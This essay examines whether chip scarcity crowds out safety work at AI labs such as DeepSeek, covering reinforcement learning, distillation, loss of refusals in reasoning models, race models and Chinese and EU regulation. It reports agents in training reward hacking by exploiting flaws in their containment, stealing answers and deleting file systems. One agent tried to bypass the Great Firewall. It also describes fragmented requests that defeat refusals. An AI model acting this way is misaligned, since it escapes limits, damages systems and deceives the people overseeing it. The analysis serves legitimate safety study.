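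### Rewards a computer can check

DeepSeek first trained each of V4's specialist copies on good examples from its field, then used reinforcement learning. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the score of each of the model's attempts at a task with the average for the group of attempts. Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. The two successful attempts score 0.75 above average and the six failures score 0.25 below it, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful ones. Many versions also adjust for how widely the scores vary.

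The method saves compute because it doesn't use a second large model to predict how well each attempt will do, but it requires a supply of tasks with reliable checks. DeepSeek largely automated the creation of these tasks for V4.1-Flash. One AI agent picks a software project and designs a task, another sets up the files and tests, and several more try to solve it. An inspector then looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek credits better tasks and training environments with essentially all the gains from this stage, and says the training algorithm contained nothing new.

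Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as whether code passes its tests, improves a model's coding skills, including those useful for attacks. It doesn't teach the model when to decline, because harmful programs such as ransomware can pass their tests too. V4.1-Flash succeeded on 15.3% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 1.8% for V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash also had a larger and better base model, so the gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek encourages people to use these skills responsibly.

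The same training also rewards cheating that passes the check. During V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek often saw agents try to get the reward without doing the task. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the systems meant to contain them, or extracted answers from the services that supplied software packages. Others deleted essential files or the whole file system. In response, DeepSeek tightened limits on what each agent could access and connect to, and counted a crashed environment as a failed attempt. Some of the behavior persisted in later testing, including on the CyberGym security test, where agents took apart core Ubuntu Linux packages to uncover vulnerabilities.

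DeepSeek's containment work is real safety work, done despite a shortage of compute. But the company had an immediate reason to do it, because an agent that steals the answers learns nothing useful and one that wipes its file system wastes chip time. A model that helps a stranger write malware causes no such problems during training.

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing, DeepSeek has V4 judge its own attempts against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Training improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this works with very few human-labeled examples. A lab could use the same method for safety by writing rubrics that reward refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones that sound alarming, but DeepSeek doesn't describe what its rubrics cover. Letting a model judge its own work is also risky, because it will reward a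 harmful answer if it doesn't notice the harm.

### Merging the specialists

DeepSeek uses distillation to combine its specialists into the single model it releases. The combined model, called the student, writes its own answers. At each token, the software compares the probabilities the student gave to every possible next token with the probabilities a specialist would have given. Training then reduces the total difference:

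L = w₁·D(student ‖ specialist 1) + w₂·D(student ‖ specialist 2) + …

Each w weights a specialist by how important DeepSeek considers it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is large when the student gives high probability to tokens to which the specialist gives low probability.

An invented example shows how this could affect refusals. Suppose a user requests attack code and the model's next step is simplified to either refusing or helping. The student refuses 60% of the time, while the coding specialist, which has practiced only on tasks it should complete, refuses 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Training can bring it to zero by making the student refuse only 10% of the time. If the specialist is instead a safety specialist that refuses 95% of the time,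 training pushes the student to refuse more often. The student's refusals therefore depend heavily on whether there is a safety specialist and which requests it handles.

DeepSeek doesn't name safety among its specialists' fields, and none of the benchmarks it lists for V4 tests refusals. But the fields it names are only examples. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for V4 and over 40 for V4.1-Flash, without publishing a full list. One of them could have covered harmful requests, and the instruction-following specialist could have had some safety training.

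According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, R1's last training stage was reinforcement learning on a wide mix of requests, and it included safety training. For V4, DeepSeek says it replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier pipeline entirely with distillation. It may have moved the safety training elsewhere, but if it didn't, V4 lost the step that would have repaired any damage the specialist training did to its refusals.

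### Reasoning training and refusals

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about such damage. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites four studies from that year which found that reasoning models were less safe than the models they were built from, unless their developers had added safety training designed for reasoning. Work from 2024 had already shown that further training on harmless material could weaken refusals in ordinary chatbots. *Self-Jailbreaking* is named for one way this can happen, in which a model trained on harmless reasoning problems uses its reasoning to get around its safety training.

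*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines when refusal disappears in several reasoning models that had received some safety training. Early in their written reasoning, the models still leaned toward refusing, but this tendency dropped sharply before the final answer. That suggests the models can still recognize a harmful request but fail to refuse it, which should be easier to fix than not recognizing it.

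*ThinkSafe* (2026) cites a study that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. A correlation between models is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model before and after training, because models differ in many other ways, but the before-and-after comparisons support the same conclusion. A lab that puts most of its later training into reasoning and coding should therefore expect the model to lose some of its refusals and should plan to restore them. This also applies to labs with ample compute, since they train reasoning models too.

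### What it costs to restore refusals

Restoring basic refusals can take very little compute. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) describes training reasoning models of several types and sizes, without reinforcement learning, on just 1,000 examples that changed how the models structured their reasoning. The paper reports strong safety results that carried over to several kinds of task and to other languages.

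This is a tiny amount of training compared with V4-Pro's full run. If each of the 1,000 examples were 10,000 tokens long, a generous estimate, one pass through them would take 10 million tokens. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, or 3.3 million times as many. Even if a model of that size needed a thousand times more safety examples, one pass through them would add only about 0.03% to its training tokens. A shortage of chips is therefore a poor reason to leave out basic refusal training.

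But refusals learned this way may fail when the model has to infer the harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's models on R1's outputs. When the harmful request appeared in one piece in a long text, both versions gave safe responses every time. When the researchers broke the request into fragments that the model had to piece together, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe, a failure that a developer testing only direct requests would have missed.

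The test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may do better. The result is still relevant to agents, which routinely piece together instructions from many files and messages. Finding such failures requires building varied tests and running them repeatedly on long texts. That work takes far more chip time and staff than the 1,000 examples did, so this is where a constrained lab could struggle.

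Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process. It may also weaken the model's reasoning. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and it would matter to any lab that attracts customers with high benchmark scores. Its size seems to depend heavily on the training method. *ThinkSafe* describes earlier work in which models became safer but reasoned less well, and proposes to avoid this by having the model write its own safety examples. The researchers steer the model toward refusing, then train it on the reasoning it produces. The model then learns from text in its own style, and the lab doesn't need another model as a teacher. In and colleagues also report that models trained with their method still do well on reasoning tasks. A lab with few researchers may find it harder to try several methods and pick a good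 one than to pay for the training.

### Learning from another company's model

DeepSeek can compare its student and specialists token by token because it owns both. A lab that wants to learn from a competitor's closed model usually sees only the text of its answers, but it can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. The lab then doesn't have to produce good examples itself by paying experts or by using compute to have its own model try each task many times. Distillation is a standard technique, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is over permission.

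The student learns what the saved answers contain. If a lab asks the teacher to solve coding problems, few of the answers will be refusals, and the lab would probably discard those as useless. The student can therefore gain much of the teacher's coding skill but little of its caution. It also can't copy safeguards outside the teacher model, such as a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the model.

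The most prominent allegation in 2026 concerns Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. The article gives no evidence from Kratsios for either claim and no response from Moonshot.

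The Decoder offers an indirect argument of its own. K3 does well on general tests but scored 32% on a test of developing exploits, where the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so training data taken from its models would contain few examples of it. K3 might therefore have learned coding from Claude without learning to attack software.

The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that K3 is generally weaker on the hardest problems and would do badly at writing exploits wherever its training data came from. In DeepSeek's comparison, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, close to Claude Opus 5's 89.1%. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, which DeepSeek describes as science-oriented, K3 scored 12.6% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%.

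If The Decoder is right, American filters have slowed the spread of hacking skills as well as protecting Anthropic's own service. The delay may be short, because a lab can train those skills directly with verifiable rewards. A student model trained this way would have no refusals copied from its teacher to limit how it uses them.

DeepSeek's statements about its training data don't rule out the use of outputs from other companies' models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but web pages can contain text copied from a chatbot. In V4's model card, DeepSeek says that it obtains its data lawfully and that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for later training "manually or automatically," with a small part possibly based on users' input. The word "automatically" doesn't identify the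 model that produced the pairs. These gaps aren't evidence that DeepSeek broke any rules.

An anonymous claim that blocked distillation helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the best hint of how much a stronger model's answers matter. If the claim is accurate, a lab that loses access to those answers has to generate more of its own, which takes compute it was already short of.

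## The view that scarcity crowds out safety work

A developer that is short of chips has to economize somewhere, and there is a serious argument that it will cut safety work first. The argument has four premises:

- Safety work uses the same scarce chips, researchers and weeks before a release as work on capability.
- Buyers pay for capability. They can see whether a model finishes a programming task, but not whether its developer tested it for help with biological weapons.
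- Much of the harm from an accident or from misuse falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.
- A developer that is behind gains more from a small improvement in capability than one that is ahead, because most of the market still belongs to its rivals.

If all four premises are true, a trailing developer that moves an hour of chip time from safety to coding loses little and may gain a lot, while a leader that does the same risks an established business to extend a lead it already has. Safety work can shrink this way without anyone being careless. Publishing weights strengthens the third premise, because the developer may never hear about the harm caused by other people's copies.

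The first three premises are claims about how the industry works. The fourth is about strategy and is the one researchers have tried to model formally.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

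A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The equilibrium safety level, up to a maximum of 1, is then:

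s = c / (en − e + 1)

With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. A team with a capability of 1 therefore chooses 0.5, and a team with a tenth of that capability chooses 0.05. This is a clear case of crowding out, but it does no damage in the model because the more capable team always wins and a losing team's AI can't harm anyone.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, a follower matters because of what it does to the leader. Let Δ be the capability gap between the top two teams. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to compete if the second amount is at least as large, which sets the leader's safety level at:

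s = Δ / e

With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the gap is as large as e, the leader can choose total safety. In this version, a follower is therefore dangerous only when it is close enough that the leader cuts safety for fear of losing.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Compute plays no part in that model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put it at the center. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

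p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so its chance of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). A and B measure how productive its safety work and its performance work are. The exponents α and β measure how quickly the results of each kind of work improve as compute grows.

The safety tax, θ, is roughly the percentage by which the odds of staying safe fall when performance rises by 1% and the developer doesn't spend more on safety. If θ is zero, better models are no harder to make safe. It can be negative if buyers think only safe systems perform well, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars.

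A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. Its expected payoff is:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The prize is worth 1, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, and d is the developer's loss from a disaster beyond the lost prize. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. This fits open-weight models better than the 2013 assumption does, because a second-place model is still publicly available.

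Doubling all of a developer's compute multiplies its odds of staying safe by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the odds get worse, because the effect of higher performance outweighs the effect of more safety work. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues therefore find that more expensive compute makes the race safer if θ is above α/β and more dangerous if it is below.

In the same model, a subsidy that narrows the gap between unequal developers reduces safety when the safety tax is high, because both are then tempted to cut corners. Subsidizing the more productive developer is better, because its larger lead relieves some of the pressure, and at very high values of θ it is best to subsidize nobody. When θ is low, subsidizing the more productive developer is worse, because the wider gap pushes the less productive one to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing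 the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case with a positive safety tax.

An extremely large subsidy to one developer, by contrast, leaves the others unable to compete, and the favored developer can then spend freely on safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. The equation for performance has a lot of experimental support, but there is much less evidence that safety grows with compute in the same way.

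### A leader and a follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and neither can buy more, so the price of compute does not enter the calculation. Let A = 10, B = 1 and α = β = ½. Let d = 0, so a developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster.

Each developer then wants the highest product of two chances, that of winning and that of avoiding a disaster. If it spends a fraction f of its compute on safety, the best choice satisfies:

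[(1 − f)/f + θ] / (1 + s) = 1 − q

The left side is the percentage by which its chance of avoiding a disaster rises when it gives up 1% of its performance. The right side is the percentage by which its chance of winning falls. Solving for both developers at once gives these results:

| Safety tax θ | Leader's compute spent on safety | Leader's disaster risk | Follower's compute spent on safety | Follower's disaster risk |
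|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 41% | 11% | 22% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 15% | 32% | 19% |

With no safety tax, the leader spends 11% of its budget on safety and the follower spends 10%. The follower is still three times as likely to cause a disaster because its budget is smaller. As the tax rises, the leader increases its share much faster than the follower does. At θ = 1, giving up 1% of performance reduces the follower's chance of winning by 0.73% and the leader's by only 0.27%, which illustrates the fourth premise.

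The follower never drops safety altogether, though. The share it gives to safety triples as the tax rises, because an unsafe win is worth nothing to it. So the example supports the claim that a constrained developer does less safety work than one with more compute, with the largest gap when the tax is high, which is weaker than the claim that safety is cut first.

Safety work also depends heavily on who bears the losses from a disaster. If θ is 1 and each developer loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth (d = 1), the follower's safety share rises from 22% to 55% and the leader's from 41% to 64%. The follower's disaster risk falls by about half, to 8%, with no extra compute.

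The next table shows the chance that at least one developer causes a disaster if the follower gets as much compute as the leader.

| Safety tax θ | Follower has a tenth of the compute | Both have the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| 1.5 | 31.3% | 36.7% |

Closing the gap improves safety when the safety tax is low and reduces it when the tax is high. At θ = 1.5, the former leader cuts its safety share from 65% to 51% once the follower catches up. Export controls on chips tend to widen the gap, so in this example they would make the world safer if the safety tax is high and more dangerous if it is low, even though the follower spends less than the leader on safety in every row.

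### Shared hazard

In several models from 2026, a disaster destroys everyone's prospects, including those of the developer that causes it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared loss makes no difference to the decision to deploy first, although one might expect it to weaken the third premise.

Tan's model has two equal players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The AI is worth V and is safe with probability π, deploying it costs I, a disaster costs each player D, and the player that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

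First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is the better choice whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Tan calls the range where players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region." The disaster term cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If a player's restraint would make its rival wait, the player would have to include D in the comparison.

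*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to addressing scarcity. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at a critical market size. According to a summary from the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then put more into both speed and safety. The effect of scarcity on safety in this model therefore depends on the number of competitors.

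The models also differ on the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed, and Armstrong and colleagues mostly find more danger with more teams. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that extra players reduce recklessness. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which risk levels can be equilibria, and all players end up at the same level.

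Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety at 5% of each lab's compute and studies speed instead. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is now the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. With three labs and Gan's illustrative values, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule for all labs. Almost all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. Raising every lab's safety share to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 54%, but the labs use part of the added safety to go faster.

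Gan's result for open source is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This counts against the view that open developers are the reckless ones. Real releases fall well short of this condition, because they come late and a lab that publishes its weights may keep its methods and data private.

The follower matters least in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the hazard depends only on how far the most capable firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower always races, and the leader decides when to pause. The follower's racing adds no risk until it catches up. This assumption makes sense for a danger that first appears at the frontier, such as losing control of a very advanced system, but not for harms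 that a trailing firm's system can also cause, such as an agent leaking passwords.

### How far the premises hold

Basic refusal training needs far less compute than long tests of agents. If scarcity crowds out safety work, we would therefore expect constrained labs to keep safeguards like refusal training and cut back on compute-heavy testing. A constrained lab that leaves out both doesn't fit that pattern.

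The premise about buyers is weaker for the kinds of safety that customers notice. A company that gives a coding agent access to its files has reason to care whether the agent deletes them. The models above also leave out regulators, who could set a minimum safety standard for all developers.

The idea of a single prize is the most doubtful part of this view. Most of these models describe a race to AGI, or to a decisive advantage, that someone wins once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this furthest. In its model, rival economies care only about their capability relative to each other, and competition drives alignment spending down to a "minimum viable floor." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether even the winner of a race between great powers would completely dominate the losers.

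MiniMax and Z.ai sell access to their models month after month. A customer who picks a cheaper coding model this year can switch next year, and a company can do well in third place. In Tan's equation, if the second player gets 40% of the value instead of nothing, the AI has to be worth five times as much before rushing is worthwhile, and if the second player gets half, rushing is never worthwhile.

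The models can still apply when the winner doesn't take the whole market. Gan's κ covers everything from a lottery to a winner-take-all race, and a market where customers can switch lies in between. Halving κ lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, but removing the contest lowers it to 12%, so even a moderate reward for speed adds a lot of risk. The equation for q in Jensen and colleagues' model can also describe market shares. A risk-neutral company values a 27% chance of winning the whole market the same as a certain 27% share, so its incentive to move chips from safety to performance is unchanged.

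The reply can't justify the models' assumption of urgency. A seller of coding tools competes on price, speed and reliability as well as capability, and if it is delayed by a month, it loses a month's sales and some customers, not the race to human-level AI. The labs' founders may nevertheless believe they are in that race. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng chose his research priorities with human-level AI in mind, so the race models may fit him better than they fit a company that depends on subscriptions.

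### Too far behind to race

A developer far behind the leader may have no reason to gamble. The follower in Armstrong and colleagues' public race gives up once the gap is large enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Jensen and colleagues can't test whether a weak developer would quit, because developers can't enter or leave the race in their model. The worked example may also overstate the follower's chances. Performance in it grows only with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a 24% to 31% chance of winning.

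*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft about races between states, gives the best answer to this objection. It compares the competitors to runners near the finish. A runner who is far behind accepts defeat, and runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting a corner. In the paper's model, the follower takes this risk when it is fairly capable and very hostile to the leader, and its willingness to do so may push the leader to take more risks too.

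DeepSeek estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months, which would put it in this middle group if it is racing for the same prize. Hostility is harder to judge. Rival governments may well see each other's victory as a catastrophe, but a start-up selling model access probably doesn't see a victory by Anthropic that way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying.

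Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect wasn't one of the study's two preregistered hypotheses, and the data supported neither of those. In the full analysis, the link between position and unsafe play was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version and not significant (p = 0.113) in another, and it also depended on the player's previous move. The opponent's last move predicted unsafe play more reliably, as players were much more likely to choose the unsafe move after seeing their opponent choose it.

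Winners had also played unsafely more often than losers on average. This is partly because unsafe moves are faster in the game, but unsafe development may also be faster in the AI industry. A company could take the lead by cutting corners on safety, then keep cutting them because a rival is close behind. If that happens, the leaders' safety work is a poor standard for judging how scarcity has affected safety work at other companies.

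## The view that labs do the safety work customers and regulators demand

A company can't legally launch a chatbot in China without filing it with the government, and a bank has to trust an agent before giving it access to accounts. This suggests that labs with scarce resources treat safety like any other feature, building the kinds that regulators or customers insist on and leaving out the rest. Most of the race models don't capture this, because they leave out regulators and assume that customers care only about capability.

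The two accounts predict different gaps in a lab's safety work. If a shortage of chips determines what a lab does, the lab should drop the safety work that uses the most compute. If demand determines it, the lab should keep work that a customer wants even if it uses a lot of compute, and skip work that nobody asks for even if it uses little. Basic refusal training takes little compute, so a lab that trains its model carefully on political questions but not on requests for malware would fit the demand account much better.

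### What customers ask for

Customers notice when an agent deletes their files or leaks a password. The lab engineers who told the newsletter China Chatbot about their work on agent safety had started months before China's internet regulator issued advice on agents, so commercial need seems to have come before regulatory pressure. But competition also pushes companies to release agents quickly. When the newsletter's author tried Tencent's version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the agent began trying to get past the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. The author blames this on the rush to market.

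Banks also have to satisfy their own regulators. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Chinese financial regulators require a risk control committee to approve high-risk uses of AI, forbid training on personal information, and require firms to report their use of outside models. A lab that wants a bank's business therefore has an incentive to show that its model is reliable and handles data properly, but the bank has little reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

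Government customers may have influenced DeepSeek. China Chatbot reports that DeepSeek's models kept more closely to official positions after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss subjects such as China's human rights record. The timing is consistent with government influence, but these findings are one tester's impressions, and China Chatbot offers the explanation only as a hypothesis.

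Z.ai has moved from installing systems at customers' sites to selling access to its models over the internet. If demand drives safety work, Z.ai should now be working more on keeping coding agents from doing damage and less on the needs of government ministries.

Customers also can't demand safer models if they can't compare how safe the models are. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tests models for safety, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymizes most of the results.

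### Launching a chatbot in China

China regulates AI through many narrow rules, an approach that The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) calls "small-incision" legislation. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to go through a filing process before launch. The developer's main steps are:

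1. It makes sure that its training data comes from lawful sources and doesn't infringe intellectual property. If people label the data, it gives them clear rules and checks their accuracy, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains.
2. It filters the data and tests the model against 31 risks listed in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The test needs at least 2,000 questions and has to cover every language and type of output the service offers.
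3. It files the service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
4. It submits any app to the app stores, which have to check that the service complies before they list it.

The CAC announced 48 newly filed generative AI services for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 for March and April. At that rate, filing is a routine part of doing business.

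After launch, the developer still has to update its test questions at least once a month. The CAC can take down services that never filed, and the founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. Companion apps with a million registered users need a separate security assessment, a threshold that MiniMax's Xingye has presumably passed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the guidelines for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks and data leaks mention the risks of frontier models only briefly.

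Political content comes first in this system. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list of 31 risks, as China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, notes. Sample questions partly written by a body that helped draft the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The 31 risks also include promoting terrorism, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so they cover some ordinary misuse. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a test based on an earlier version of the standard. Its questions check whether a model recognizes risky content and declines to produce it, not how much the model could help an attacker.

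Labs can do worse even on work that regulators require. DeepSeek's R1 answered 65% of the questions on values correctly in that test, compared with 92% for V3, the model it was built from. Regulators may also enforce the rules less strictly than they are written. China Chatbot's author heard in conversation that the CAC was being relatively hands-off so that the industry could develop, although the labs still depend on it for permits.

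### What changed in China in 2026

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1 commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. This gives later rules a legal basis but doesn't require developers to do anything new.

In April, the Chinese government told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need outside expert review. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the draft required a committee only "where conditions permit," and that the final version dropped this exception. A small lab can pay an outside center to do the review. The review requirement is the closest the Chinese rules come to making a company consider serious harm before it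 builds a model, but its effect depends on standards that official institutes have yet to write.

Rules on AI companions followed on July 15. They ban virtual partners for minors, require parental consent for users under 14, and oblige companies to step in when, for example, a user talks about suicide. MiniMax has the most to do to comply because it runs companion apps. The rules cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, so they don't apply to DeepSeek's coding agents.

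There is guidance for agents, and standards are to follow. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to agents, mainly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. It proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Courts may add some pressure too. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has said that the provider of a generative AI service is liable only if it is at fault, but that more autonomous systems call for more care. A lab that can show it tested its agent properly should therefore be better placed if someone sues.

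Chinese officials have also begun to talk about loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer steer or stop. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, makes preventing loss of control one of five principles and warns that AI's ability to improve itself may outrun human control. But the framework also calls innovation the top priority and says it aims to build a practical consensus. The same month, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security had called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system to control AI risks. None of this yet requires a lab to test for loss of control before it releases a model.

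A national AI law could change that. At a news conference on November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle. That could include testing during development, which the current rules barely touch, or it could mean more of the existing content checks.

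The justice minister made a similar promise in the spring, saying that work on AI legislation would speed up this year. Opinion in China is divided. At least four groups of legal scholars have drafted AI laws, while two articles in state media argued in April that it was too early for one. One of the drafts, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations. If the final law does the same, it could be years before labs have a specific duty to test for catastrophic risks.

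### What binds Mistral

Mistral has to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write technical documentation for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. A company can do all of this without checking whether its model is dangerous.

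The AI Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk," including open-weight ones. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list. The developer must then:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will;
2. test the model for systemic risks, including through simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds;
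3. protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering;
4. track serious incidents after release and report them.

In 2025, Mistral signed a code of practice that describes these duties in more detail. For a model with systemic risk, a company that follows the code writes a safety framework and sends the Commission a report before release. The company must examine whether the model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it could manipulate people on a large scale, and whether people could lose control of it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

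At least one regulator with power over sales, the EU, does require tests for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Its rules apply to the largest models, including those that Chinese developers offer in Europe. China's own rules don't require such tests.

But the compute threshold favors developers that use few chips. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the first Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model that Mistral released in 2025, would have needed about 69 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. V4-Pro's main run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, although later training also counts and may have pushed the total above it. V4.1-Flash's main run used less than half as much compute as V4-Pro's, yet the model is much better at exploiting software flaws than V4-Flash was. A lab that becomes more efficient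 can build a more dangerous model and stay below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate the model individually.

This is how the rules compare across the five kinds of safety work:

| Kind of safety work | China | EU, all general-purpose models | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with content rules | Required before and after launch | Copyright only | Copyright only |
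| Safeguards against misuse | Required for listed types of content | Not required | Required for severe risks |
| Security of agents against hijacking | Guidance, with standards planned | Not required | Only where hijacking could cause severe harm |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Long-term work | Ethics committees, and guidance on loss of control | Not required | Safety framework under the code, but no duty to do alignment research |

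### The companies' defense

In February 2026, industry insiders made a version of the demand argument in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They said that Chinese companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them through a Western lens. The argument has some merit, because a company that tests its models on thousands of questions and updates those questions every month is doing safety work, even if an American evaluator wouldn't look for it.

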